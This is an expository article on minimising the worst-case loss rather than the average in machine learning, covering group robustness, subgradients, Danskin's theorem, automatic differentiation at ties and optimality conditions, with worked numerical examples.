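# Minimising the worst loss instead of the average: non-differentiability, optimality conditions and solution methods

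## What does it mean to minimise the worst loss instead of the average?

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means choosing parameters that keep the model's errors small on examples with known answers. A loss function turns each error into a number that is close to zero when the model's output is nearly right and larger the further off it is. Each example has its own loss, and usually no choice of parameters minimises all the losses at once. Training therefore requires combining them into a single number to minimise. Almost everyone uses the average. The alternative is to choose the parameters that make the largest loss as small as possible.

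Write w for the parameters, a list of d numbers. The data give N individual losses f_1(w), ..., f_N(w), all functions of the same w. The average loss is

(f_1(w) + ... + f_N(w)) / N

and the worst loss is

F(w) = max_i f_i(w),

the largest individual loss at w.

Minimising the average loss is called empirical risk minimisation, where the "risk" is the expected loss over the whole population that the data come from. Nobody can compute the risk from a sample, and *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) presents minimising the sample average as the basic way to approximate the risk's minimiser. Minimising the worst loss has no single name. Papers call it minimising the maximal loss, maximum risk minimisation, minimax learning or group distributionally robust optimisation, which makes the literature harder to search.

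### A small example

Suppose we fit a single number w to the data 0, 1 and 5 with squared loss. The individual losses are w², (w − 1)² and (w − 5)². Their average has derivative 2w − 4, so it is smallest at w = 2, the mean of the data. The worst loss is smallest at w = 2.5, the midpoint of 0 and 5, because any other w is more than 2.5 away from one of those two points.

| | loss on 0 | loss on 1 | loss on 5 | average loss | worst loss |
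|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 2 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 4.67 | 9 |
| w = 2.5 | 6.25 | 2.25 | 6.25 | 4.92 | 6.25 |

Going from 2 to 2.5 reduces the worst loss by almost a third and raises the average loss by about 5%. It also worsens the fit for two of the three data points.

The worst loss can never be below the average, so a guarantee on the worst loss is stronger than the same guarantee on the average, as Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) point out in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*. For example, the zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. On 1,000 examples, an average loss of 0.01 allows ten mistakes, while a worst loss below 1 allows none. If some w brings every loss to zero, that w minimises both objectives. Even then, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler add, approximate solutions to the two problems can be very different, and training normally produces only approximate solutions.

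### Examples, groups and tasks

Everything so far holds whatever the index i counts. In Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler's work, it counts training examples, so N is the size of the data set and may be in the millions.

N can also count groups of examples. Each individual loss is then an average over the members of one group, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) states the problem this way, choosing the parameters that minimise the largest group average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, did this with photographs of birds. They placed waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land, giving four groups. Of the 4,795 training pictures, only 56 show a waterbird on land. In the average loss, those 56 pictures carry a little over 1% of the weight. In the worst loss over groups, their average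 is one of only four losses, and whenever it is the largest, it alone sets the value being minimised. Treating each bird picture separately would give N = 4,795 instead of N = 4, and in general a different best w. The same paper also uses 162,770 celebrity faces in four groups and 206,175 sentence pairs in six.

Groups can come from how the data were collected rather than from the researcher's suspicions about them. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), each group corresponds to a combination of medical tests that doctors ordered. How common each combination is depends on clinical practice, which may change after training. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) has one loss for each training environment, which is a source of data with its own distribution.

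Each individual loss may also measure the error on a whole task. Multi-task learning, which trains for several related problems together, traditionally minimises the mean loss over tasks. Mehta, Lee and Gray (2012), in *Minimax Multi-Task Learning and a Generalized Loss-Compositional Paradigm for MTL*, minimise the maximum instead. Their motivating example is a company that predicts how users would rate songs, with each user treated as a task. The company may care more about a minimum level of accuracy for everyone than about the best average, because users with poor predictions complain or leave.

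In every case, F is the maximum of N functions of w, so the mathematics is the same. The cases differ in N and in how much computation it takes to evaluate one f_i, since computing a group's loss requires going through all of the group's examples. The losses also have to be comparable. If errors on one task are measured in metres and errors on another in centimetres, the task measured in centimetres will nearly always have the largest loss, whichever task the model is worse at.

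### Two ways to get rid of the maximum

The epigraph form adds one new variable, a number t that acts as a ceiling:

minimise t over w and t, subject to f_i(w) ≤ t for i = 1, ..., N.

For any particular w, the lowest ceiling that satisfies all N inequalities is F(w). Pushing t down as far as it will go therefore means finding the w with the smallest worst loss. (The epigraph of a function is the set of points on or above its graph, and the solution is the lowest point of that set.)

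In the small example, a ceiling of t = 9 allows w from −3 to 3 for the data point 0, from −2 to 4 for the data point 1, and from 2 to 8 for the data point 5. Any w from 2 to 3 satisfies all three. Lowering t shrinks the intervals. At t = 6.25, the interval for 0 ends at 2.5, where the interval for 5 begins, and no w satisfies a lower ceiling.

This form helps because the objective is just t and each constraint involves a single loss, whose derivatives are unchanged, but it adds N constraints to the problem.

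The weights form keeps a maximum but moves it from the losses to a set of weights. Let p = (p_1, ..., p_N) be non-negative weights that sum to one. Then

F(w) = max over p of [p_1 f_1(w) + ... + p_N f_N(w)].

A weighted average cannot exceed the largest number being averaged, and it equals that number when all the weight is on it. At w = 2 the three losses are 4, 1 and 9. Equal weights give an average of 4.67, and the weights (0, 0, 1) give the maximum, 9. If several losses tie for the largest, any split of the weight among them gives the same maximum.

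Minimising the worst loss is the same as minimising a weighted average of the losses under the least favourable weights p. Ordinary training is the case p_i = 1/N for every i. The least favourable weights are not known beforehand, because they depend on w and the best w depends on p. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler treat this as a game between one player who picks w and another who picks p, which is the idea behind the reweighting methods.

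When the losses belong to groups, Sagawa and colleagues take the weights p to be the mix of groups that the model may meet in use, and they allow every mix. Doing well on every mix is equivalent to doing well on each group separately, because at least one of the least favourable mixes always consists of a single group. The idea belongs to distributionally robust optimisation, the study of decisions that hold up under the least favourable probability distribution in some set. Often that set contains only distributions close to the training data. *Thinking Inside the Ball* (Carmon, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2021) describes the worst loss as an extreme case, in which the set contains every possible p.

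### Three classical instances

Chebyshev fitting looks for the curve that minimises the largest error. With inputs a_i, targets b_i and a model that is linear in w, the individual losses are |a_i · w − b_i|. The epigraph form then minimises t subject to −t ≤ a_i · w − b_i ≤ t for every i. These constraints are linear in w and t, so a standard linear-programming solver can handle the problem. The small example is a Chebyshev fit of a constant, since squaring the distances changes neither which one is largest nor which constant minimises the largest one.

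The hard-margin support vector machine separates two classes of points with a hyperplane that stays as far as possible from the nearest point. Let each point x_i have a label y_i of 1 or −1, and let w be a vector of length at most one, perpendicular to a hyperplane through the origin. The margin of point i is y_i (w · x_i). When w has length one, this is the point's distance from the hyperplane, with a minus sign if the point is on the wrong side. If the losses are f_i(w) = −y_i (w · x_i), the largest loss is the negative of the smallest margin, so minimising the worst loss maximises the smallest margin. The length of w must be limited because doubling w would double every margin without moving the hyperplane. Carmon and colleagues single this problem out as the case of linear individual losses, and Clarkson, Hazan and Woodruff (2010) write it in the weights form in *Sublinear Optimization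 for Machine Learning*.

The smallest enclosing ball is the ball of least radius that contains a given set of points. James Joseph Sylvester posed the two-dimensional problem in 1857, and it still arises in placing a facility so that the furthest customer is as near as possible. The individual losses are the squared distances ‖w − a_i‖² from the centre w to the points a_i, and the smallest worst loss is the square of the radius. Minimising the average of the same losses would put w at the mean of the points. The small example is a one-dimensional case, where a ball is an interval. The shortest interval containing 0, 1 and 5 has centre 2.5 and radius 2.5, so the smallest worst loss is 2.5² = 6.25. *Optimization Algorithms for Faster Computational Geometry* (2014) also starts from the weights form, and uses a theorem of Maurice Sion to swap minimising over w and maximising over p without changing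 the answer.

### What the problem is easily confused with

Adversarial training also puts a maximum inside a minimisation. Its purpose is a model that withstands small, hostile changes to its inputs. The objective, as *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) gives it, is

(1/N) × the sum over i of [max over Δ_i of the loss on example i with its input shifted by Δ_i].

Adversarial training maximises the loss on each example over perturbations of that input, then averages the results. An example that the model gets badly wrong still has a weight of only 1/N. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) has the same structure, with each perturbation limited to a ball of fixed radius. In the notation used here, adversarial training changes the functions f_i and then minimises their average. Taking the maximum over examples as well would give a different objective.

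In statistics, "minimax" usually refers to a worst case over what might be true. A rule for estimating an unknown quantity θ from noisy data has an expected error for each possible value of θ, and a minimax rule makes the largest of these expected errors as small as possible. A minimax rate describes how fast the smallest achievable worst-case error falls as the sample grows. In *Approximate Minimax Estimation of a Bounded Normal Mean via Stochastic Mirror Ascent* (2026), θ is the mean of a normal distribution and lies between −m and m, so the worst case is taken over that whole interval rather than over a list of N training losses. Mehta and colleagues distinguish their minimax learning from this usage in a footnote.

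The distinction is not perfectly sharp. *The Simulacrum* (2026), on training models to forecast time series, starts with the statistical criterion, which is the largest expected loss over all the random processes that might generate the data. Each training step then simulates a finite batch of processes, estimates one loss for each, and tries to reduce a smooth approximation of the largest. Within a batch, this is the worst loss in the sense used here, with N the number of processes. However, the batch may not include a rare process with a high loss.

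### Convex, Lipschitz and smooth

Results about the worst loss nearly always assume some of the following about the individual losses.

- A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph.
- A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its value changes by at most L times the distance moved.
- A function is smooth with constant L if its gradient exists everywhere and is Lipschitz with constant L.

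Carmon and colleagues use the last definition. In other branches of mathematics, "smooth" often means that derivatives of every order exist.

The squared loss (w − 5)² is convex and smooth with constant 2. It is Lipschitz with constant 10 between w = 0 and w = 5, but not on the whole line, because its slope grows without limit. The losses of a neural network are generally not convex in w.

The maximum of convex functions is convex, and the maximum of functions that are Lipschitz with constant L is also Lipschitz with constant L. But the maximum of smooth functions may not be smooth, even when every individual loss is a parabola.

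## Why is the worst loss not differentiable, and what replaces its gradient?

In the small example, F consists of two pieces of parabola that meet at a corner. To the left of w = 2.5, the data point 5 has the largest loss, so F(w) = (w − 5)². To the right, the data point 0 has the largest loss, so F(w) = w². The data point 1 lies between the other two, so its loss is never the largest. At w = 2.5, the left piece has slope 2 × (2.5 − 5) = −5 and the right piece has slope 2 × 2.5 = 5. Because these slopes differ, F has no derivative there.

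With more losses and parameters, whether F is differentiable at w depends on the active losses, meaning those equal to F(w). If only one loss is active, it exceeds all the others by some gap, and because the losses are continuous, a small enough change in w cannot close that gap. F therefore equals that loss near w and has the same gradient (the vector of slopes with respect to each of the d parameters). If two or more losses are active, F has a kink at w unless they all have the same gradient there. For instance, two copies of one training example have equal losses everywhere, but this tie does not cause a kink.

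### Why the minimum usually lies on a kink

Kinks are rare. The small example has only one on the whole line. More generally, Rademacher's theorem, which Bolte and Pauwels (2019) recall in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, states that a Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere, so a point picked at random has zero probability of being a kink.

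Minimisation often leads to points where the largest losses are equal, though. In the small example, increasing w from 2 lowers the loss on 5 and raises the loss on 0 until they are equal at w = 2.5, and beyond that F goes up again. Whenever lowering the largest loss raises another one, the two eventually become equal in the same way.

For F to have no kink at its minimum, one loss must normally be larger than all the others there. F equals that loss nearby, so the point must also be a minimum of that loss by itself. The loss therefore exceeds all the others even when w is chosen only to reduce it. This can happen when a loss has a high minimum value. For example, adding 20 to (w − 1)² puts the minimum of F at w = 1, where the three losses are 1, 20 and 16 and F is smooth. Without such an outlier, at least two losses are active at the minimum.

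### Danskin's theorem

A kink rules out a gradient, but F still has a slope in every direction. For a direction v, define

F′(w; v) = the limit of [F(w + tv) − F(w)] / t as t shrinks to zero through positive values.

If the individual losses are smooth, then

F′(w; v) = the largest of ∇f_i(w) · v over the active losses i.

This is Danskin's theorem for finitely many functions. A short step t in direction v changes each loss by t ∇f_i(w) · v, plus an error negligible compared with t. If t is small enough, losses that were below the maximum stay below it. The active losses all start at the same value, so the one that increases fastest, or decreases slowest, becomes the new maximum. The argument does not require the losses to be convex.

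At w = 2.5 in the small example, the active losses have slopes 5 and −5. F changes at the larger of the two rates, so it rises at rate 5 when w moves right. Moving left reverses both signs, and the larger rate is again 5. F is therefore not differentiable at this point, because a differentiable function's slope in direction −v is always minus its slope in direction v.

John Danskin gave the result in a 1967 monograph on max-min problems and weapons allocation. The result also covers a maximum over infinitely many functions, under conditions that guarantee the maximum is attained. *On the theory of non-linear minimax problems* (Dem'yanov and Malozemov, 1971) surveys the theory of such slopes, first for finitely many functions and then for the general case.

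### The subdifferential

For a convex function, a subgradient at w is a vector g that satisfies

F(u) ≥ F(w) + g · (u − w) for every u.

The right-hand side is an affine function with slope g that equals F at w and never rises above it. If F is smooth at w, the gradient is the only g that satisfies the inequality. At a kink, the affine function can tilt without rising above F, so more than one g satisfies it. The subdifferential at w is the set of all g that do.

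For the worst loss of smooth convex functions, this set is the convex hull of the active gradients, the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights that sum to one.

Every such average is a subgradient. Each active loss is convex, so f_i(u) ≥ F(w) + ∇f_i(w) · (u − w). Averaging these inequalities with weights p_i gives Σ p_i f_i(u) ≥ F(w) + g · (u − w), where g is the weighted average of the gradients. A weighted average of losses at u cannot exceed F(u), so F(u) ≥ F(w) + g · (u − w).

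No vector g outside the hull is a subgradient. A hyperplane separates g from the hull, so some direction v satisfies g · v > ∇f_i(w) · v for every active i. By Danskin's theorem, g · v then exceeds the slope of F in direction v. For a small enough step t > 0, F(w + tv) is therefore less than F(w) + t g · v, which violates the definition of a subgradient.

At w = 2.5, the subdifferential is the interval from −5 to 5. When the losses are smooth but not convex, the subgradient inequality may fail far from w, but the convex hull of the active gradients still determines the slope in every direction at w, so it is still called the subdifferential.

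Boyd's lecture slides *Subgradients*, written for a Stanford course, give the hull rule, which uses the gradients of all active losses to find the whole subdifferential. They also give a weak rule, which finds one subgradient by taking the gradient of any active loss. Evaluating F already identifies the largest loss, so finding a subgradient requires computing only one gradient more. Boyd notes that many algorithms need only one subgradient per step.

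In some models a single active gradient is also mostly zeros. In *Exploiting Subgradient Sparsity in Max-Plus Neural Networks*, Enaieh and Fercoq (2026) minimise the worst loss over training examples for networks whose units output the largest of several sums. Only the inputs that attain the maximum affect the output. On images of handwritten digits, before any training, 82% of the entries in a subgradient of the average loss were non-zero, compared with an average of 4.8% for a single image. A step that follows only the worst example therefore changes few parameters.

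### The steepest descent direction

Any active gradient is a subgradient, but stepping against it may raise F. Take two parameters, x and y, and two losses that near the origin are

f_1 = 10 + x + 4y and f_2 = 10 + x − y.

The two losses are equal wherever y = 0, so F looks like a valley whose floor runs along the x-axis and slopes down towards negative x. The active gradients at the origin are (1, 4) and (1, −1). The table shows how fast each loss changes for a small multiple of each of four possible steps.

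| step | change in f_1 | change in f_2 | change in F |
|---|---|---|---|
| against the gradient of f_1: (−1, −4) | −17 | +3 | +3 |
| against the gradient of f_2: (−1, 1) | +3 | −2 | +3 |
| against their plain average: (−1, −1.5) | −7 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| against the shortest vector in the hull: (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The hull is the vertical segment from (1, −1) to (1, 4). Its closest point to the origin is (1, 0), which puts weight 1/5 on the first gradient and 4/5 on the second. Of the four steps, only the one in the direction opposite to this vector lowers both losses. It runs straight down the valley floor, while each of the other three climbs one of the walls.

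If descent is possible, the steepest direction is −g, where g is the shortest vector in the hull. Any other vector c in the hull satisfies g · c ≥ ‖g‖², since otherwise moving slightly from g towards c would give a shorter vector. Every active loss therefore falls at a rate of at least ‖g‖² in direction −g, so F falls at a rate of at least ‖g‖ per unit of distance. No direction v of length one gives a faster rate than ‖g‖, because the slope of F along v is at least g · v by Danskin's theorem, and g · v ≥ −‖g‖.

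*Dual Certified White-Box Inference for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) proves a more general version that allows constraints on the variables and other ways of measuring length. *Computation of maximal turning points by a variational approach* (2014) treats the opposite problem of raising the minimum of several functions as fast as possible, and its solution also uses the shortest vector in a convex hull.

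When g is zero, no direction lowers F to first order, which is the starting point for the conditions that hold at a minimum.

Computing g requires all the active gradients, and g can still give a poor direction near the valley floor. At x = 0, y = 0.01, just off the floor, only f_1 is active, so the hull is the single vector (1, 4). The steepest descent direction is therefore (−1, −4), which points almost straight across the valley. F falls only until the step reaches the floor, at 0.0025 times that vector, and then rises on the other side.

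### Why descent with a fixed step fails

Gradient descent repeatedly replaces w by w minus a step size times the gradient. On the average loss of the small example, a step size of 0.1 removes 20% of the remaining distance to the minimum each time, so w converges to 2. Applied to the worst loss, the same rule gives

- 0.8w + 1 when w is below 2.5, and
- 0.8w when w is above 2.5.

From w = 2, the iterates are 2.6, 2.08, 2.66, 2.13, 2.70 and so on. The worst loss starts at 9 and goes through 6.76, 8.53, 7.10, 8.23 and 7.32. The very first step produces the best value of the whole run. Eventually w alternates between 2.22 and 2.78, where the worst loss is 7.72 against a minimum of 6.25. (The exact cycle is 20/9 and 25/9: multiplying 25/9 by 0.8 gives 20/9, and 0.8 × 20/9 + 1 gives 25/9.)

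On a smooth function, gradients shrink as w approaches a minimum, so the steps become shorter even with a fixed step size. Here the slope of F has a magnitude of about 5 however close w is to 2.5, so each step near the minimum moves w by about 0.5. A step size of 0.01 narrows the cycle to 2.475 and 2.525, with a worst loss of 6.38, but w still does not converge.

The slope also jumps from −5.02 to 5.02 between 2.49 and 2.51. If a function is smooth with constant L, a gradient step with any step size below 2/L lowers it unless the gradient is already zero. Over this interval L would have to be at least 502, and over a shorter interval around the kink it would have to be larger still. No finite L is large enough, so no fixed step size is guaranteed to lower the function from every point.

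A step against a subgradient may also fail to lower F. At 2.6, the step lowers F only if the step size is below 0.038, because a larger one carries w past 2.4, the point on the other side where F has the same value. At 2.51, the limit is 0.004. Exactly at a kink, the limit can be zero, as the plane example shows. A method that requires every step to lower F may therefore take such short steps that it gets stuck. With convex losses, a short enough step still brings w closer to the minimum even when it raises F, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate restore convergence.

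### What automatic differentiation returns at a tie

Most machine-learning code computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which breaks a computation into elementary operations and combines their derivatives with the chain rule. Taking a maximum is one such operation. When several losses tie for the maximum, the weight each one gets in the gradient depends on which function the programmer calls.

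PyTorch's *torch.amax* documentation describes two conventions for assigning the gradient when entries tie. The function amax, and the function max when it covers all entries at once, split the gradient evenly among the tied entries. Along a single axis, max also returns the index of a largest entry and gives that entry the whole gradient. Python's built-in max gives the whole gradient to the first tied value, as a reply in the forum thread *Difference between SelectBackward and MaxBackward1* demonstrates. In the JAX library, argmax returns the smallest index among tied entries, so code that looks up the worst loss by index and differentiates it uses the gradient of the first tied loss.

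At w = 2.5 in the small example, averaging the slopes of the two active losses gives (5 − 5)/2 = 0, so w stays at the minimum. Using only the first active loss gives a slope of 5, so a step size of 0.1 moves w to 2 and raises the worst loss from 6.25 to 9.

Both conventions return subgradients when the losses are smooth. According to PaddlePaddle's *amax* documentation, the library's *max* passes the full gradient to every tied entry. The weights of two tied losses then add up to 2, so the result is generally not a subgradient. PyTorch once used the same rule but replaced it for this reason, as a developer explains in the forum thread *Different behaviour when min/max reduce over all vs dim*.

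According to PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, where a convex operation has no gradient, the library uses the subgradient of minimum norm, because "it is the steepest descent direction". But PyTorch applies this rule to each elementary operation separately. For the maximum as a function of the losses, this subgradient weights the tied losses equally. The chain rule then turns these weights into the average of the active gradients, which need not be the shortest vector in their convex hull. In the plane example, a step based on this average raises F, although a descent direction exists.

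This rarely matters for the outer maximum, because two losses seldom agree in every digit. Near-ties on either side of a kink cause far more trouble.

### When the individual losses have kinks of their own

Everything so far assumed smooth individual losses. Many neural networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output max(0, t) for an input t and have a kink at t = 0. The losses then have kinks too, so an active loss may have no gradient to include in the hull.

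Minima also tend to lie on these kinks. *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2017) studies the average of a piecewise linear classification loss. The ReLUs divide the parameter space into cells, and inside each cell the loss is a sum of terms that are linear in each layer's weights when the other layers are fixed. Such a function cannot have a local minimum inside a cell unless it is constant there. All other local minima lie on the boundaries between cells, which have zero volume. Since this loss is an average, the kinks arise without any maximum over examples.

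Clarke's generalised gradient extends the subdifferential to such functions. At a point w, it is the convex hull of all limits of gradients along sequences of differentiable points converging to w. For a ReLU at zero, the nearby gradients are 0 and 1, so the generalised gradient is the interval from 0 to 1. For a maximum of smooth losses, it is again the convex hull of the active gradients.

The generalised gradient contains zero at every local minimum, but it can fail to give the correct slopes. Suppose a model outputs |w|, which two ReLUs can compute, and the target is 1. The squared loss (|w| − 1)² has a peak at w = 0, where the slopes on either side are 2 and −2. The generalised gradient there is the interval from −2 to 2, which contains zero even though the loss falls at rate 2 in both directions. Danskin's formula, applied to this interval, would incorrectly give a rise at rate 2.

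A quasidifferential avoids this error by using two sets of vectors, one for upward kinks and one for downward kinks. The slope in direction v is the largest g · v over the upward set plus the smallest g · v over the downward set. Peiris and Sukhorukova (2025), in *Nonsmooth Optimisation and neural networks*, use this to fit a single unit so that its largest absolute error is as small as possible. The hull of active gradients is enough for a smooth unit, but not for a leaky ReLU, whose slope for negative inputs is small and positive instead of zero. Where the output is too low, the error is the target minus the output, and the minus sign turns the unit's upward kink into a downward one.

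Automatic differentiation computes neither of these objects reliably. For example, the function ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) equals t, so its derivative is 1 everywhere. But software that assigns ReLU a slope of 0 at zero returns 0 − 0 = 0 at t = 0. This value is not a subgradient of t under any definition, and gradient descent would stop if it landed there.

Bolte and Pauwels introduced conservative fields to describe what the software returns. A conservative field assigns a set of vectors to each point. Along any path, if we choose one vector from the set at each point and integrate its inner product with the path's velocity, the result must equal the change in the function from the start of the path to the end, whichever vectors we choose. A wrong value at the single point t = 0 does not change the integral, so the definition allows it.

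Conservative fields agree with the gradient almost everywhere, and they obey the chain rule, which Clarke's generalised gradient does not always do. Bolte and Pauwels prove that automatic differentiation returns members of a conservative field if the derivative used for each elementary operation also comes from one. The maximum is one such operation, so the result covers the worst loss. For |max(x, y)| at the origin, the conservative field obtained this way is two triangles that touch at a corner, whereas Clarke's generalised gradient is the whole diamond containing them.

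For the functions in practical use, the exceptions lie on finitely many surfaces of dimension below d, but the minimum of F usually lies on such a surface. The inner operations also hit their kinks more often than smoothness almost everywhere would suggest. Bolte and Pauwels drew random weights for small ReLU networks and found that, for some combinations of width and depth, some unit received an input of exactly zero with clearly non-zero probability. These networks had no constant terms, so once every unit in a layer outputs zero, all later units receive exactly zero.

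Enaieh and Fercoq used conservative fields to train directly on the worst loss. On 60,000 images of digits, they took 100,000 steps whose size depended on the current loss, then 100,000 steps of a small constant size. The worst loss fell to about 1.64, compared with 2.30 for a model that gives all ten digits equal probability. The step-size rule in the first phase assumed that the worst loss could reach zero. It is unclear from this result how much of the remaining 1.64 comes from the constant step size and how much from the network or its non-convex losses.

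## What must be true at a minimum of the worst loss?

At a minimum of F, even a local one, no direction lowers the worst loss. The shortest vector in the convex hull of the active gradients must therefore be zero, since otherwise F would fall in the opposite direction. In other words, zero lies in the hull and is itself a subgradient. Written out, there are weights p_1, ..., p_N such that

- no weight is negative and the weights sum to one,
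- p_i = 0 for every loss that is not active, and
- p_1 ∇f_1(w) + ... + p_N ∇f_N(w) = 0.

This is the first-order condition for the worst loss. The weights p_i are its multipliers, and any point that satisfies it is a stationary point. The condition for the average loss has the same form, but with every p_i fixed at 1/N instead of unknown. Dem'yanov and Malozemov surveyed conditions of this kind and their geometry in 1971.

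In the small example, the three losses have gradients 5, 3 and −5 at w = 2.5. The losses on 0 and 5 are active, and the multipliers are 1/2, 0 and 1/2, since 5/2 − 5/2 = 0. No other weights on the two active losses sum to 1 and make the weighted gradients cancel.

If inactive losses could get weight, the conditions could hold at a point that is not stationary for F. At w = 2 the gradients are 4, 2 and −6, which add up to zero, so equal weights meet the other two requirements. This shows only that 2 minimises the average loss. The only active loss there is the one on 5, and its gradient is −6, so 2 is not a stationary point of F.

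If the individual losses have kinks of their own, Clarke's generalised gradients replace the gradients. *Necessary Optimality Conditions for Nonsmooth Minimax Problems* (Luu and Oettli, 1992) proves a version that also covers infinitely many losses. For finitely many Lipschitz losses and no constraints on w, the condition requires zero to lie in the convex hull of the generalised gradients of the active losses.

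### The same condition from the epigraph form

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions are the standard first-order conditions for minimising a smooth objective under inequality constraints. They attach a non-negative multiplier to each constraint. The gradient of the objective plus the sum of the constraints' gradients, weighted by their multipliers, must be zero, and any constraint that holds with strict inequality must have a multiplier of zero.

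In the epigraph form, the variables are w and t, the objective is t and the constraints are f_i(w) − t ≤ 0. Adding the weighted constraints to the objective gives

t + p_1 (f_1(w) − t) + ... + p_N (f_N(w) − t).

The derivative with respect to t is 1 − (p_1 + ... + p_N), so the multipliers must sum to one. The gradient with respect to w is the weighted sum of the losses' gradients, which must be zero. At the minimum t equals F(w), so the inactive losses' constraints are slack and their multipliers are zero. These are the same requirements as before.

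KKT conditions can fail at a minimum under some constraints. For example, minimising w subject to w² ≤ 0 gives w = 0, the only allowed point, but the constraint's gradient is zero there, so no multiplier can cancel the objective's gradient of 1. The epigraph form never has this problem, because raising t loosens all N constraints at once. *Minimax asymptotics* (2025) derives the multipliers this way and notes that the resulting condition is equivalent to F having no negative slope in any direction.

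The weights form gives the same result, since it requires w to be stationary for the weighted average and p to put all its weight on the largest losses. But *Min-Max Optimization for Robust Nonlinear Least Squares Problems* (Chen and Kelley, 2024) shows that in min-max problems in general, a point can satisfy a first-order condition for each variable without being a solution. In the simplest case of its example, we choose x to minimise the largest value of (x − y)² over all y between −δ and δ. The solution is x = 0, where the largest value is δ². Yet both derivatives are zero at any pair with x = y, where the objective is 0 and y minimises it instead of maximising it. This cannot happen with the worst loss, because the weighted average is linear in p, so any p that satisfies the first-order condition for a maximum is a maximum.

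### Convex losses need nothing more

Suppose that every loss is convex and that w satisfies the first-order condition with weights p. Then for any other point u,

F(u) ≥ Σ p_i f_i(u) ≥ Σ p_i f_i(w) + (Σ p_i ∇f_i(w)) · (u − w) = F(w).

The same two inequalities showed that every weighted average of active gradients is a subgradient. Here the weighted average is zero, so w is a global minimiser of the worst loss.

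In the small example, the weighted average is

w²/2 + (w − 5)²/2 = 6.25 + (w − 2.5)².

F is at least as large as this everywhere, so it never goes below 6.25. The two multipliers give a one-line proof that 2.5 minimises F.

*A Unified Study of Necessary and Sufficient Optimality Conditions* (Dolgopolik, 2020) extends the result to problems with constraints on w. If the losses and constraints are convex, the existence of multipliers at a point still guarantees that it is a global minimum. Guaranteeing that multipliers exist at a minimum also requires Slater's condition, which for inequality constraints means that some point satisfies them all strictly.

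Without convexity, the first-order condition can hold at a point that is not a minimum. Take two parameters x and y and the losses

f_1 = x + y² and f_2 = −x − 3y².

At the origin both losses are zero and their gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the condition holds with both multipliers equal to 1/2. But at x = −0.02, y = 0.1 both losses are −0.01, so the origin is not a local minimum of the worst loss.

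This failure is easy to miss because F rises along every straight line out of the origin. Along the y-axis it equals y², and in any other direction it has a positive slope at the origin. But F decreases along the curve x = −2y², where both losses equal −y².

### The second-order condition

A direction v is critical if F has zero slope along it, so first-order information does not determine whether F goes up or down. The second-order condition concerns the curvature of the weighted sum of losses in these directions. H is the sum of the losses' matrices of second derivatives, weighted by the multipliers p. Dolgopolik proves both halves of this condition, which are as follows for unconstrained w.

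- At a local minimum, every critical v has some multipliers for which v · Hv ≥ 0.
- If every critical v other than zero has some multipliers for which v · Hv > 0, a stationary point is a local minimum, and near it F grows at least in proportion to the squared distance.

If a point has several possible sets of multipliers, different directions may use different sets.

In the example with the curved path, the critical directions run along the y-axis. The two losses have second derivatives 2 and −6 in y, which average to −2, so the condition correctly fails.

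The example also shows why the weighted sum is the right quantity to examine. On a path x = cy², the losses are (c + 1)y² and (−c − 3)y². Changing c raises one loss and lowers the other, but their average stays at −y². Choosing c = −2 makes both losses equal to −y², so both fall as y moves away from zero.

The worst loss F can also have a minimum where one of the active losses curves downwards. Of the losses x + 3y² and −x − y², the second curves downwards, but their average is y². F is never below the average and is zero at the origin, so the origin is a minimum.

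### Sharp minima

Some minima have no critical directions at all. In the small example,

F(2.5 + h) = 6.25 + 5|h| + h²,

so near the minimum the worst loss grows in proportion to the distance instead of its square. This is a sharp minimum: for some ρ > 0 and every u close to w,

F(u) ≥ F(w) + ρ‖u − w‖.

For unconstrained w, Dolgopolik proves that w is a sharp minimum exactly when F has a positive slope in every direction, and that this holds exactly when zero is in the interior of the hull of active gradients. The survey *Optimality Conditions for Multivariate Chebyshev Approximation* (2023) treats sharpness as the convex counterpart of strong minimality, a notion from approximation theory.

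A convex hull in d dimensions needs at least d + 1 corners to have an interior. Suppose exactly d + 1 losses are active at a stationary point and their gradients are in general position, meaning here that any d of them are linearly independent. Then all d + 1 multipliers must be positive, because if one were zero, d or fewer linearly independent gradients would combine to zero, which is impossible.

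For any nonzero direction v, the slopes ∇f_i(w) · v of the active losses have a weighted sum of zero, with positive weights. The slopes cannot all be zero, because the gradients span the whole space, so at least one is positive. That loss rises along v, and F rises with it. The minimum is therefore sharp, and the argument uses neither convexity nor second derivatives.

One of Dolgopolik's examples has two parameters and the losses 5x + y, −5x + y and x² + y² + 4y. At (0, −3) all three equal −3. Their gradients are (5, 1), (−5, 1) and (0, −2), so each multiplier is 1/3. F has its smallest slope, 1, in the direction (0, 1).

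If the losses are smooth and at most d of them are active at a minimum of F, that minimum is not sharp. Some weighted average of the active losses' gradients is zero, so these gradients span fewer than d dimensions, and F has zero slope in any direction perpendicular to all of them. A model with at least as many parameters as losses can therefore have a sharp minimum only if individual losses have kinks.

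A sharp minimum can also need more than d + 1 active losses. For example, with d = 2, the maximum of x, −x, y and −y has a sharp minimum at the origin. If we drop any one of the four losses, the maximum stays level in some direction from the origin, so the minimum is no longer sharp.

 Without the loss y, for example, the maximum is zero all the way along the positive y-axis.

### How many losses carry weight

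At most d + 1 of the active losses need positive multipliers, however many are active. This follows from Carathéodory's theorem, by which any point in the convex hull of a set in d dimensions is a weighted average of at most d + 1 points of the set.

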